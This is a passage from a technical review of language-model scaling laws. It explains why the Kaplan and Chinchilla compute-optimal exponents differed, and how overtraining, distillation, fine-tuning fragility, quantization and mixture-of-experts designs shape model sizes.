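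A mismatched learning-rate schedule raises the loss, but this alone doesn't mean it changes the best split between parameters and tokens. Two groups tested whether it does, and neither found much effect. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, compared a single schedule per model with six schedules of different lengths. With six, the exponent for model size rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, although it should have fallen if the schedule explained the disagreement. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, matched the schedule to the length of each run, and the exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57. They later obtained 0.50 with a learning rate that did not decline.

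### Parameters left out of the count

Pearce and Song traced the gap to the embedding parameters, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out of N. If a model keeps its proportions as it grows, its embedding parameters grow with its width, but its other parameters grow with the cube of its width. A thousandfold increase in N therefore comes with only a tenfold increase in embedding parameters. In a very small model, nearly all the parameters are embedding parameters, so the total also grows only about tenfold.

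Leaving out the embeddings changes the apparent effect of size on loss. In the 2022 loss formula, the size term falls as N^−α, and the best size for a compute budget C grows as C^(β/(α+β)). For very small models, the omission in effect replaces α with α/3. With α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, this raises the exponent on compute from 0.51 to 0.76. The distortion disappears in large models, where embeddings are a negligible share of the parameters, but embeddings make up half the total at around 20 million parameters. Kaplan and colleagues fitted one line through models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, so their fit included models affected by the distortion.

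Pearce and Song simulated 20 models over that range with the 2022 loss formula. When they left embeddings out of the parameter count, the fitted exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, which gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings.

That is enough to explain the whole published gap, but the experiments were tiny. Embeddings matter most at such sizes, and the models processed only 16 tokens at a time. Porian and colleagues worked at roughly the scale of the 2020 experiments and found that the parameter count explained a smaller part of the gap.

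### Correcting the 2020 experiments step by step

Porian and colleagues analyzed more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They used two collections of web text, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb. OpenWebText2 resembles the data Kaplan and colleagues used, and RefinedWeb resembles about half of DeepMind's. They first copied the main settings from the 2020 Kaplan study and then corrected them one after another.

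| Settings | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 | – |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 38–48% |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 28–31% |
| Learning-rate decline matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 8–9% |
| Optimizer tuned, constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 | 16–22% |

The last layer turns the model's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues probably left it out of their compute count because it shared its parameters with the embeddings. But unlike an embedding lookup, the last layer is a full matrix multiplication, so leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. This explanation overlaps with Pearce and Song's.

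Warmup is the opening phase of a training run, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. Many small models should have finished training before then, but they needed extra tokens to get through the warmup. As a result, the best number of tokens looked too high at small budgets and seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

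The final correction was to the settings of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters. With batches of about 524,000 tokens, the smallest models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size, and also adjusted how strongly the optimizer smooths out noise between steps. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the resulting law predicts a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

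The series starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88. They knew their batches were too large for small models and adjusted the result by calculation to 0.73. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they kept their tuned optimizer but went back to the long warmup and to leaving the last layer out of the count. Those two faults therefore explain nearly all of the difference between the published exponents, 0.73 and 0.50.

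Applying the corrections in a different order would change the percentages in the table somewhat. Porian and colleagues also tuned their settings for runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favored that ratio. They checked their tuning data and concluded that the effect was probably small.

All of these faults shrink as models grow, so they moved the lower end of the fitted line much more than the upper end and made the line too steep. They were also hard to notice, because two of their effects on the loss curve nearly cancelled out. Long warmups and large batches made the loss look too high for a given budget, while the uncounted last layer made the budget look too small. The 2020 law could therefore predict loss fairly well and still give the wrong model size.

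### Mistakes in the 2022 fit

The 2022 paper had errors too, although they did not overturn its main result. Besiroglu and colleagues re-examined its third method, the fitted loss formula. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 runs from a published chart, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its color. Their main fit excluded five runs that had very little text per parameter and unusually high losses.

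| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Exponent for N | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting error over all runs instead of summing it. This made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the lead authors confirmed. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even less accurate, raising the text term by about 13% for a run of 100 billion tokens.

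The early stop also explains the implausibly narrow interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues, whose own 80% interval is about 50 times wider, calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

With the new constants, the best size for Gopher's compute is about 72 billion parameters instead of 40 billion, so the ratio of training tokens to parameters falls from about 70 to about 20. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the refit is compatible with any ratio from 4 to 40.

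The parameter counts in the 2022 paper are also ambiguous. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that a standard formula gave counts that differed from the reported ones for all 50 models listed, by up to 15%. The best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever count they used. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the level of the ratio but not its trend. Adding a fixed number to every count changed the trend, much as leaving out the embeddings had done in 2020. Shifts of up to 40 million parameters, trivial for a model with 16 billion, produced values of α from 0.20 to 0.48.

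### How far 20 to 1 holds

Meta fitted its own scaling law before it built Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model released in 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets of up to 10²² FLOP. It then extrapolated the law to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Meta chose 405 billion parameters and described the model as approximately compute-optimal.

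The ratio of 41 tokens per parameter departs from the 2022 rule because of a small difference in the exponent. Czech and colleagues recovered a token exponent of 0.537 from Meta's published curves, compared with 0.50 in the 2022 rule. At 10²² FLOP, the limit of the experiments, Meta's law gives about 21 tokens per parameter. The ratio nearly doubles only because Meta extended the law to 3,800 times as much compute.

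Czech and colleagues also fitted the full loss formula to the same data and concluded that Meta had overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. They estimated that the best design would have been a model of 600 to 650 billion parameters trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or around 16 tokens per parameter. Yet they estimated that the error wasted only 6.5% of the training compute, or $1.4 million. Meta had also noticed that loss depends less on the exact split between parameters and tokens as compute budgets grow. A developer can therefore miss the best size by a wide margin and waste little compute, which makes the size of any particular model hard to predict.

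The best ratio also depends on what counts as a token. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,300 models whose tokens ranged from single characters to groups of words. The best amount of text was close to 60 bytes per parameter however they divided it. That is about 13 tokens per parameter with Llama 3's vocabulary, which averages 4.57 bytes per token, but about 60 if every character is a token.

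The evidence on data quality is mixed. DeepSeek measured a size exponent of 0.58 on OpenWebText2 and argued that better text favors larger models. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same collection and suspected that DeepSeek had repeated some of the text, since the collection has only about 30 billion tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio between 10 and 12 for several ways of selecting web text, with no clear trend as compute rose. The optimizer also affects the fitted law. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026), switching optimizers has the same effect on the law as multiplying the amount of text by a constant.

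Differences of this kind change the level of the ratio. It is harder to tell whether the ratio also drifts as compute grows, but this matters more for long-range forecasts. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models and fitted a more flexible formula, Farseer, in which the benefit of more text depends on model size. They found that the best ratio rises steadily with compute and that 20 to 1 holds only around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP. Farseer predicted the loss of larger models with an average error of 0.5%, compared with 2.7% for the 2022 formula.

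Li and colleagues also note that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 have high ratios. This is weak support, because developers often train on extra text to make a model cheaper to run.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the Farseer data in *Skaling* and found the opposite trend. They raised the sum of the size and text terms to a fitted power, so that the benefit of each depends on the other. With this formula, the best ratio falls with compute, roughly as C^−0.11. An estimate made directly from the measured losses, without assuming a formula, gave a similar fall. But for a separate set of models they trained at Meta, their formula implies a rising ratio. They concluded that whether the ratio rises or falls depends on the data and the architecture.

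*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) makes a theoretical case for a constant ratio. It argues that the size and text terms both shrink with an exponent of one third. If so, the best size always grows as C^0.50, and the ratio stays constant as compute grows, though its value can vary. Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 are close to one third. On present evidence, 20 tokens per parameter is a reasonable estimate for models like Chinchilla at similar compute budgets, but it is much less certain for other models and budgets.

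### Small errors over a long extrapolation

If compute rises a thousandfold, the best model becomes about 155 times larger with an exponent of 0.73 (1,000^0.73), but only about 32 times larger with an exponent of 0.50. The forecasts differ by a factor of almost five, even if both start from the same model.

DeepMind compared the two laws directly at 10²¹ FLOP, where they gave optimal sizes of 4.68 and 2.86 billion parameters. The table extends both laws from these starting points.

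| Training compute | Best size, exponent 0.73 | Best size, exponent 0.50 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 4.68 billion | 2.86 billion | 1.6-fold |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 720 billion | 90 billion | 8-fold |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 21 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 23-fold |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 112 trillion | 2.9 trillion | 39-fold |

The 2020 law could thus fairly be read as predicting a model of 100 trillion parameters for about twice the training compute of Grok 4. That prediction depended on an exponent distorted by warmup lengths and an uncounted layer in models with a few million parameters.

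The remaining doubt about the ratio matters much less, because the best size changes only with the square root of the ratio. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a ratio of 4 gives a dense model of about 2 trillion parameters, and a ratio of 40 gives about 650 billion. Even the larger model is a tenth of the size the 2020 exponent predicts.

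## Training smaller models on far more text

Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but this 2022 rule doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. From 2023 on, many developers trained smaller models on far more text than the rule calls for. This overtraining takes more compute to reach the same loss, but the smaller model then takes less compute each time it is used. Overtraining also allowed training compute to grow while the parameter count stayed the same.

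### Adding the cost of use

Over its lifetime, a dense model needs about

6ND + 2NT

operations, where T is the number of tokens it reads and writes for its users. Hoffmann and colleagues had fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem around. They fixed the loss and looked for the N and D that make this total as small as possible.

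The 2022 loss formula, with its size term A/N^α and text term B/D^β, shows why the best N falls as T rises. If a developer makes the model 1% smaller, the size term rises by about α percent of its value. To keep the loss constant, the text term has to fall by the same amount, which takes R percent more text, where

R = (α × A/N^α) / (β × B/D^β).

The cost of training then changes by R − 1 percent, and the cost of use falls by 1 percent. At the best size these changes cancel out, so 6ND × (R − 1) = 2NT, or

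T = 3D × (R − 1).

If nobody uses the model, T is zero and R is 1, which is the compute-optimal split. Heavier use requires a higher R, which means a smaller model trained on more text.

Sardana and colleagues solved the problem numerically with DeepMind's original constants. The best way to match a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model that will process 100 billion tokens after training is to train a 6-billion-parameter model on 18% more text. The best way to match a 30-billion-parameter model that will process 10 trillion tokens is to train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text, which reduces total compute by 28%.

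The method requires developers to predict demand before training. It also assumes that two models with the same loss would get the same requests, although the researchers note that a faster model might attract more use.

### Two models with the same loss

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, its avoidable loss works out to 0.156, of which 0.081 comes from the model's limited size and 0.075 from its limited training text.

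In a model half the size, the size term rises to 0.103, so the text term has to fall to 0.053 to keep the loss the same. That takes 3.65 trillion training tokens. Training the smaller model requires 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 5.9 × 10²³, but it uses 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer operations for each token it processes for users. After processing about 2.6 trillion tokens for users, the smaller model has used less compute in total, and after 10 trillion it has used 26% less.

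The table lists other models with the same loss. The last column shows the amount of use at which each size has the lowest total compute.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Best for this many tokens of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | about 0.1 trillion |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 trillion |
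| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 9 trillion |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 313 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 42 trillion |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 814 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 140 trillion |

These are plausible amounts for a popular product. If 300 million people each made one request of 1,000 tokens a day, the model would process about 110 trillion tokens in a year. The best size would then be about 21 billion parameters, less than a third of Chinchilla's.

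The savings have a limit. A model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla's loss with any amount of text, because its size term alone would exceed Chinchilla's whole avoidable loss. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, estimated that a developer could match Chinchilla's performance with a tenth of the compute per use by using 100 times as much compute in training. But with the corrected constants, the largest possible saving per use is about 6.5-fold.

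The most overtrained rows also lie outside the range of DeepMind's experiments, most of which used less than about 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on much more text. The smallest reached 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others at most 1,000. Loss was still falling at the end, and scores on a broad set of tests improved with it. The researchers saw no evidence in this of a minimum model size, but a loss that is still falling can level off before it reaches a given target.

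They also found that formulas fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of more text at extreme ratios. The fitted loss floor, E, rose from 0.17 to 1.45 when they included their longest runs. Heavy overtraining is therefore probably less effective than the table suggests, and the smallest models in the table would need more text.

### Why the cost in dollars favors small models more

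Counting operations understates the cost of running a model. During training, chips process many tokens at once and typically reach 40% to 60% of their peak speed. When a model generates text, the chips spend most of their time reading parameters from memory. Sardana and colleagues assumed 50% of peak speed for training and 1% for generation, so an operation takes about 50 times as much chip time during generation as in training.

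For a model of Chinchilla's size and quality that will process 2 trillion tokens, they calculated that the compute-optimal design takes only 1.3% more operations than the best alternative but costs 36% more. If each written token cost 50 times as much, the break-even point in the example above would fall from 2.6 trillion tokens to about 50 billion.

Careful engineering narrows the gap. Liquid AI, which develops small models for phones and other devices, measured a 350-million-parameter model generating 40,400 tokens per second on one H100 chip. By the 2N rule, generating those tokens uses about 3% of the chip's peak speed. The chip also processed at least four input tokens for each token it generated, which brings the total to about 14%.

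### Tokens per parameter since 2022

Most figures in the following table come from Epoch AI, which has compiled data on the training of open models, and from Sardana and colleagues. Ai2 (2025), a nonprofit research institute, published the dataset size for its Olmo 3 models. The 2026 entries are from Liquid AI, which reports a training budget of 28 trillion tokens on its *LFM2.5-350M-Base* model page, for example.

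| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA 7B | February 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
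| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 248 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | about 35 trillion | about 1,100 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 5.9 trillion | 184 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | January 2026 | 1.2 billion | 28 trillion | 23,000 |
| LFM2.5 350M | March 2026 | 0.35 billion | 28 trillion | 80,000 |
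| LFM2.5 230M | 2026 | 0.23 billion | 19 trillion | 83,000 |

The Qwen3 figure is an indirect estimate. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a Hugging Face post, reports that Olmo 3 matched Alibaba's Qwen3 32B with about a sixth of the training tokens, which implies roughly 35 trillion for Qwen3. Some developers disclose too little even for such an estimate. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes Google models with 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters, but Kili Technology, a data-labeling company, notes that Google has published no training token count for any of them.

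According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training tokens per active parameter in open models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to mid-2025. By then, recent models were trained on about 400 tokens per parameter, roughly 20 times the ratio recommended in 2022.

Meta trained Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion. Both have 70 billion parameters, so a chart of parameter counts shows no progress between them. Training compute rose 7.5-fold by the 6ND formula and almost tenfold by Epoch AI's estimates of 8.1 × 10²³ and 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute for Llama 3 70B could have trained a model with about 230 billion parameters.

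Llama 3 8B took almost as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B, with about a ninth of the parameters. By the corrected loss formula, a compute-optimal model with 34 billion parameters could have reached the same loss as Llama 3 8B with less than a fifth of its training compute. A size of 8 billion parameters minimizes the total compute for training and use if the model processes about 190 trillion tokens after training. If generating text costs 50 times as much per operation as training, that size minimizes total cost at about 4 trillion generated tokens. These numbers are rough, because the formula was fitted to models trained on other text and with far fewer tokens per parameter.

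The largest dense models stayed much closer to 20 tokens per parameter. Besides LLaMA 65B and Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI lists Falcon 180B at 19 and Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 at 26. Developers usually train a family of models on the same collection of text, so the smallest member has the highest ratio. OpenAI did this with the GPT-3 family in 2020, but Meta's collection for Llama 3 was 50 times larger.

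Liquid AI's models are an extreme case. In *Introducing LFM2.5*, the company says it extended training from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens to find out how good a model with about a billion parameters could become. The corrected formula implies that a 2-billion-parameter model could match the loss of LFM2.5 350M with about a hundredth of the training compute. But the company builds models for devices with little memory, which limits the number of parameters, and training on more text is one of the few remaining ways to improve a model of that size.

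Projects with small training budgets and modest expected use still have reason to follow the 2022 rule. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model with a planned budget of $5,000, including about $4,000 for the main training run. Its developers could afford about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP and a single attempt, so they trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

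### Learning from a larger model

Distillation from a larger model is another way to improve small models. Ordinary training text shows only which token came next. A larger model also gives probabilities for the other tokens that could have followed, so the small model can learn more from the same text. If those probabilities are not available, developers can have the larger model write text and train the small model on it.

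Several of the models released since 2025 use some form of distillation. According to *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), Liquid AI trained the predecessors of the LFM2.5 models to match a larger model's probabilities for its most likely next tokens. The company also used its 350-million-parameter model as a teacher when it fine-tuned the 230-million-parameter one. Mistral made models with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters from a model with 24 billion. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), it repeatedly removed parts of the larger model and trained what remained to imitate the original.

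Ege Erdil of Epoch AI thought in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled their leading products from larger models as well. He listed distillation among the causes of the shrinkage in models after GPT-4, along with high demand, the 2022 scaling law, longer reasoning and synthetic data (training text written by models). Producing synthetic data takes compute, so a developer can use more compute per training token without enlarging the model trained on it.

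Distillation still requires someone to train the larger model. The size of a product therefore does not show how large a model its developer has built, and applying 6ND to the small model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher.

### Long reasoning makes each token matter more

Reasoning models write many tokens before they answer. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees, an answer costs about eleven times as much as it would without the reasoning, and the user has to wait while the model reasons. Erdil argued that this gave developers a strong reason to shrink their models, since generating text at human reading speed was no longer fast enough.

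In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied a related method in which a model attempts each problem k times and succeeds if at least one answer is correct. They gave every model the same compute at run time, so a model half the size got twice as many attempts. They extended the scaling law to choose N, D and k together. The best models were much smaller than the 2022 rule recommends and were trained on much more text.

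To check this, the researchers added 21 overtrained models to 85 that Porian and colleagues had trained. At a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best overtrained model beat the best compute-optimal one on all eight tests. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, a model with 37 million parameters, trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, scored 49.9%, compared with 27.3% for one with 455 million parameters. The run-time budget allowed about 27 attempts by the smaller model and two by the larger.

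The experiment covers only models with fewer than a billion parameters. On three of the four established tests, both kinds of model solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The scoring also assumes that someone can recognize the correct answer among many attempts, which is easy when the answer is a program that automatic tests can check, but not for most questions.

Smaller models may also need longer reasoning to reach the same result. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, one group of models needed about 111,000 tokens, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. If both groups followed the square-root rule, the weaker models would be about a third of the size and would need more than four times as much run-time compute to reach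 that score. Erdil likewise expected larger models to gain more from big run-time budgets, because small ones may lose track of long texts or miss complex patterns.

Serving capacity remains scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. This shortage sustains the pressure to lower the cost per token, though it does not always favor the smallest model.

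### Harder fine-tuning

After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune a model, for example to follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that training on more text can make the fine-tuned model worse. They took saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its training run and fine-tuned each on the same instructions. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterwards it scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on several standard tests. It then performed at the level of the version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

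To find the cause, the researchers trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the finished parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained on more text. Longer training made the models better but also more fragile, and past some point the fragility outweighed the improvement. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

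In OLMo-1B, the decline began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues did not see it in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. The experiments therefore don't show whether larger models avoid the decline or would also show it after longer training.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) traced much of the fragility to the learning rate. As developers lower it towards the end of training, the loss becomes more sensitive to small changes in the model's parameters. The researchers also fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at different learning rates. Among versions that had learned the new task equally well, those fine-tuned at a lower rate had kept more of their earlier abilities. The fragility therefore depends partly on the training schedule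 and the fine-tuning method, which developers can change.

Roberts and colleagues also fine-tuned their overtrained models. The advantage of extra text shrank somewhat, but the small models still did better than the compute-optimal ones at equal run-time compute. Liquid AI fine-tunes its models after training them on about 80,000 tokens per parameter, so fine-tuning is still possible after heavy overtraining, although the company might get better results from a less fragile model.

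### Greater loss from compression

Developers often store a finished model at lower precision to save memory, for example by rounding each parameter from 16 bits to 4. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured how much this rounding raises the loss. They trained models with 30 million to 220 million parameters on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens and rounded them afterwards. The increase in loss was roughly

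δ = K × (D^γ₁ / N^γ₂) × e^(−P/γ₃),

where P is the number of bits per parameter and K and the three γs are fitted constants. Because γ₁ and γ₂ were similar, the damage depends mainly on tokens per parameter. Each bit removed multiplies it by a constant factor.

At a high enough ratio of training text to parameters, further training increases the loss from rounding by more than it reduces the original loss, so a model stored at low precision gets worse with more text. The researchers observed this in their smallest models at very low precision. They suggest that a model trained on more text stores more information in each parameter, so each rounding error does more harm.

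This makes overtraining less useful for devices with little memory, where models need both few parameters and few bits per parameter. But Kumar and colleagues ran most of their experiments on very small models and checked the results only up to 1.7 billion parameters. Rofin and colleagues also cite evidence that rounding errors grow when the learning rate falls, so the amount of text may not be the only cause.

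### The supply of text

Small models can use very high ratios of tokens to parameters because even 80,000 tokens per parameter comes to only 28 trillion tokens for a model with 350 million parameters. For the largest models, there may not be enough text. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* considers a training run of 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 14 times the estimate for Grok 4. At 60 tokens per parameter, that run would train a model with 4.4 trillion active parameters on 260 trillion tokens, more than seven times the largest token count in the table of models above. At Llama 3 70B's ratio of 214, the same compute would require about 500 trillion tokens.

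Developers can train a model on the same text more than once. According to *Musings on Text Data Wall*, experiments from 2023 suggest that five passes through a collection work about as well as one pass through five times as much text, and that 15 passes still help. With five passes, the run at 60 tokens per parameter would need 52 trillion distinct tokens.

Olmo 3 matched Qwen3 32B with about a sixth of the tokens, which suggests that better selection can also reduce the amount of text needed. If text still runs short, developers have to put more of any additional compute into parameters, synthetic data or later stages of training. Scarce text therefore limits overtraining most at the largest compute budgets, where it could lead developers to make models larger again.

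## Models that use only part of their parameters at a time

Overtraining keeps the whole model small, so each token takes little compute. Mixture-of-experts models also reduce compute per token, but they do it by leaving most of their parameters unused for any given token. Many of the largest models with published sizes now work this way.

### How the router chooses experts

Each layer of a dense Transformer has one feed-forward network, which processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. The router is a small matrix of parameters trained along with the rest of the model.

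When a token reaches the layer, the router multiplies the token's list of numbers, x, by this matrix to get one score per expert. The layer picks the k experts with the highest scores and skips all the others. Each chosen expert processes the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores:

output = Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(x), with gᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ).

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, sᵢ is its score, and both sums cover only the chosen experts. If a layer picks two experts with scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Many models also have one or two shared experts that process every token. The next layer has its own experts and router, so the router there chooses again for the same token.

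*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces mixture-of-experts models to work from 1991. In that design, every expert processed every input, so computation grew in proportion to the number of experts. Later networks ran only the top few experts for each input, and GShard and the Switch Transformer brought this method to large Transformers.

An expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so a router that favors a few experts early on leaves the rest untrained. Developers therefore push the router to use the experts more evenly. One common method adds a small number to each expert's score when the layer chooses experts. After every training step, the training program raises this number for experts that received too few tokens and lowers it for those that received too many. The number affects which experts the layer chooses but not how it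 weights their outputs.

### One model, two counts

The active count is roughly the parameters that every token uses plus a fraction k/E of the routed experts' parameters, where E is the number of routed experts per layer. The total and active counts can be far apart, as in Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has a width of 7,168 and each expert has an inner width of 2,048. Each expert consists of three 7,168 × 2,048 matrices, or 44 million parameters. With 384 routed experts in each of 60 layers, the experts hold about 1.01 trillion of the model's 1.04 trillion parameters. Each token uses eight routed experts and one shared expert per layer, or 23.8 billion parameters. Attention and the other parts bring the active count to 32.6 billion.

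Training compute follows the active count:

C ≈ 6 × active parameters × D.

Skipped experts require no arithmetic, and the routers add very little. Kimi K2's routers have about 165 million parameters, half a percent of the active count. Training the model on 15.5 trillion tokens therefore took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly ten times as much as training GPT-3.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, checked this formula against a detailed count of operations. The formula was close to the count at every level of sparsity they tried, and closer for larger models. But they assumed passages of 2,048 tokens, and longer passages require more of the attention operations that involve no parameters. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, trained fairly small models on passages of 8,192 tokens. Their designs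 needed 7 to 17 operations per active parameter for each token, instead of 6.

The table gives both counts for GPT-3 and several recent sparse models. The figures for DeepSeek V4-Pro come from the Chinese news site Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026), and those for Kimi K3 from *Kimi K3* (2026). *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describe two models from a project funded by the Korean government. The newest model in the table, from *K2-Horizon* (2026), is open and is unrelated to Kimi K2.

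| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity (total/active) | Routed experts per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 1 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 | 8 of 256 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 32 | 8 of 384 |
| A.X K1 | January 2026 | 519 billion | 33 billion | 16 | 8 of 192 |
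| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 | 16 of 896 |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 21 | 8 of 256 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | November 2026 | 375 billion | 23 billion | 16 | – |

Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3, but only three-fifths as many are active for each token. It therefore needs about 208 billion operations to generate a token, compared with 350 billion for GPT-3. A chart of total parameters shows large growth over these six years, even though the number of active parameters fell.

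The total and active parameter counts can also change independently between models. Kimi K2 is based on DeepSeek-V3's design but has 54% more total parameters and 13% fewer active ones. A.X K2 has a third more total parameters than A.X K1 and the same number of active ones.

Because of this separation, the parameter counts in the old forecasts no longer imply as much computation per token. In 2021, a dense model with 10 trillion parameters would have needed 57 times as much computation per token as GPT-3. At Kimi K3's sparsity, a model with the same total would use about 370 billion parameters per token, roughly twice as many as GPT-3.

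### How much compute sparsity saves

Studies of sparse models measure sparsity in different ways. The Kimi team divides the number of routed experts by the number chosen for each token, which gives 48 for Kimi K2. Abnar and colleagues use the share of experts that stay idle, which is 98% for the same model. Both measures indicate more sparsity than the ratio of total to active parameters does, because every token uses the attention parameters.

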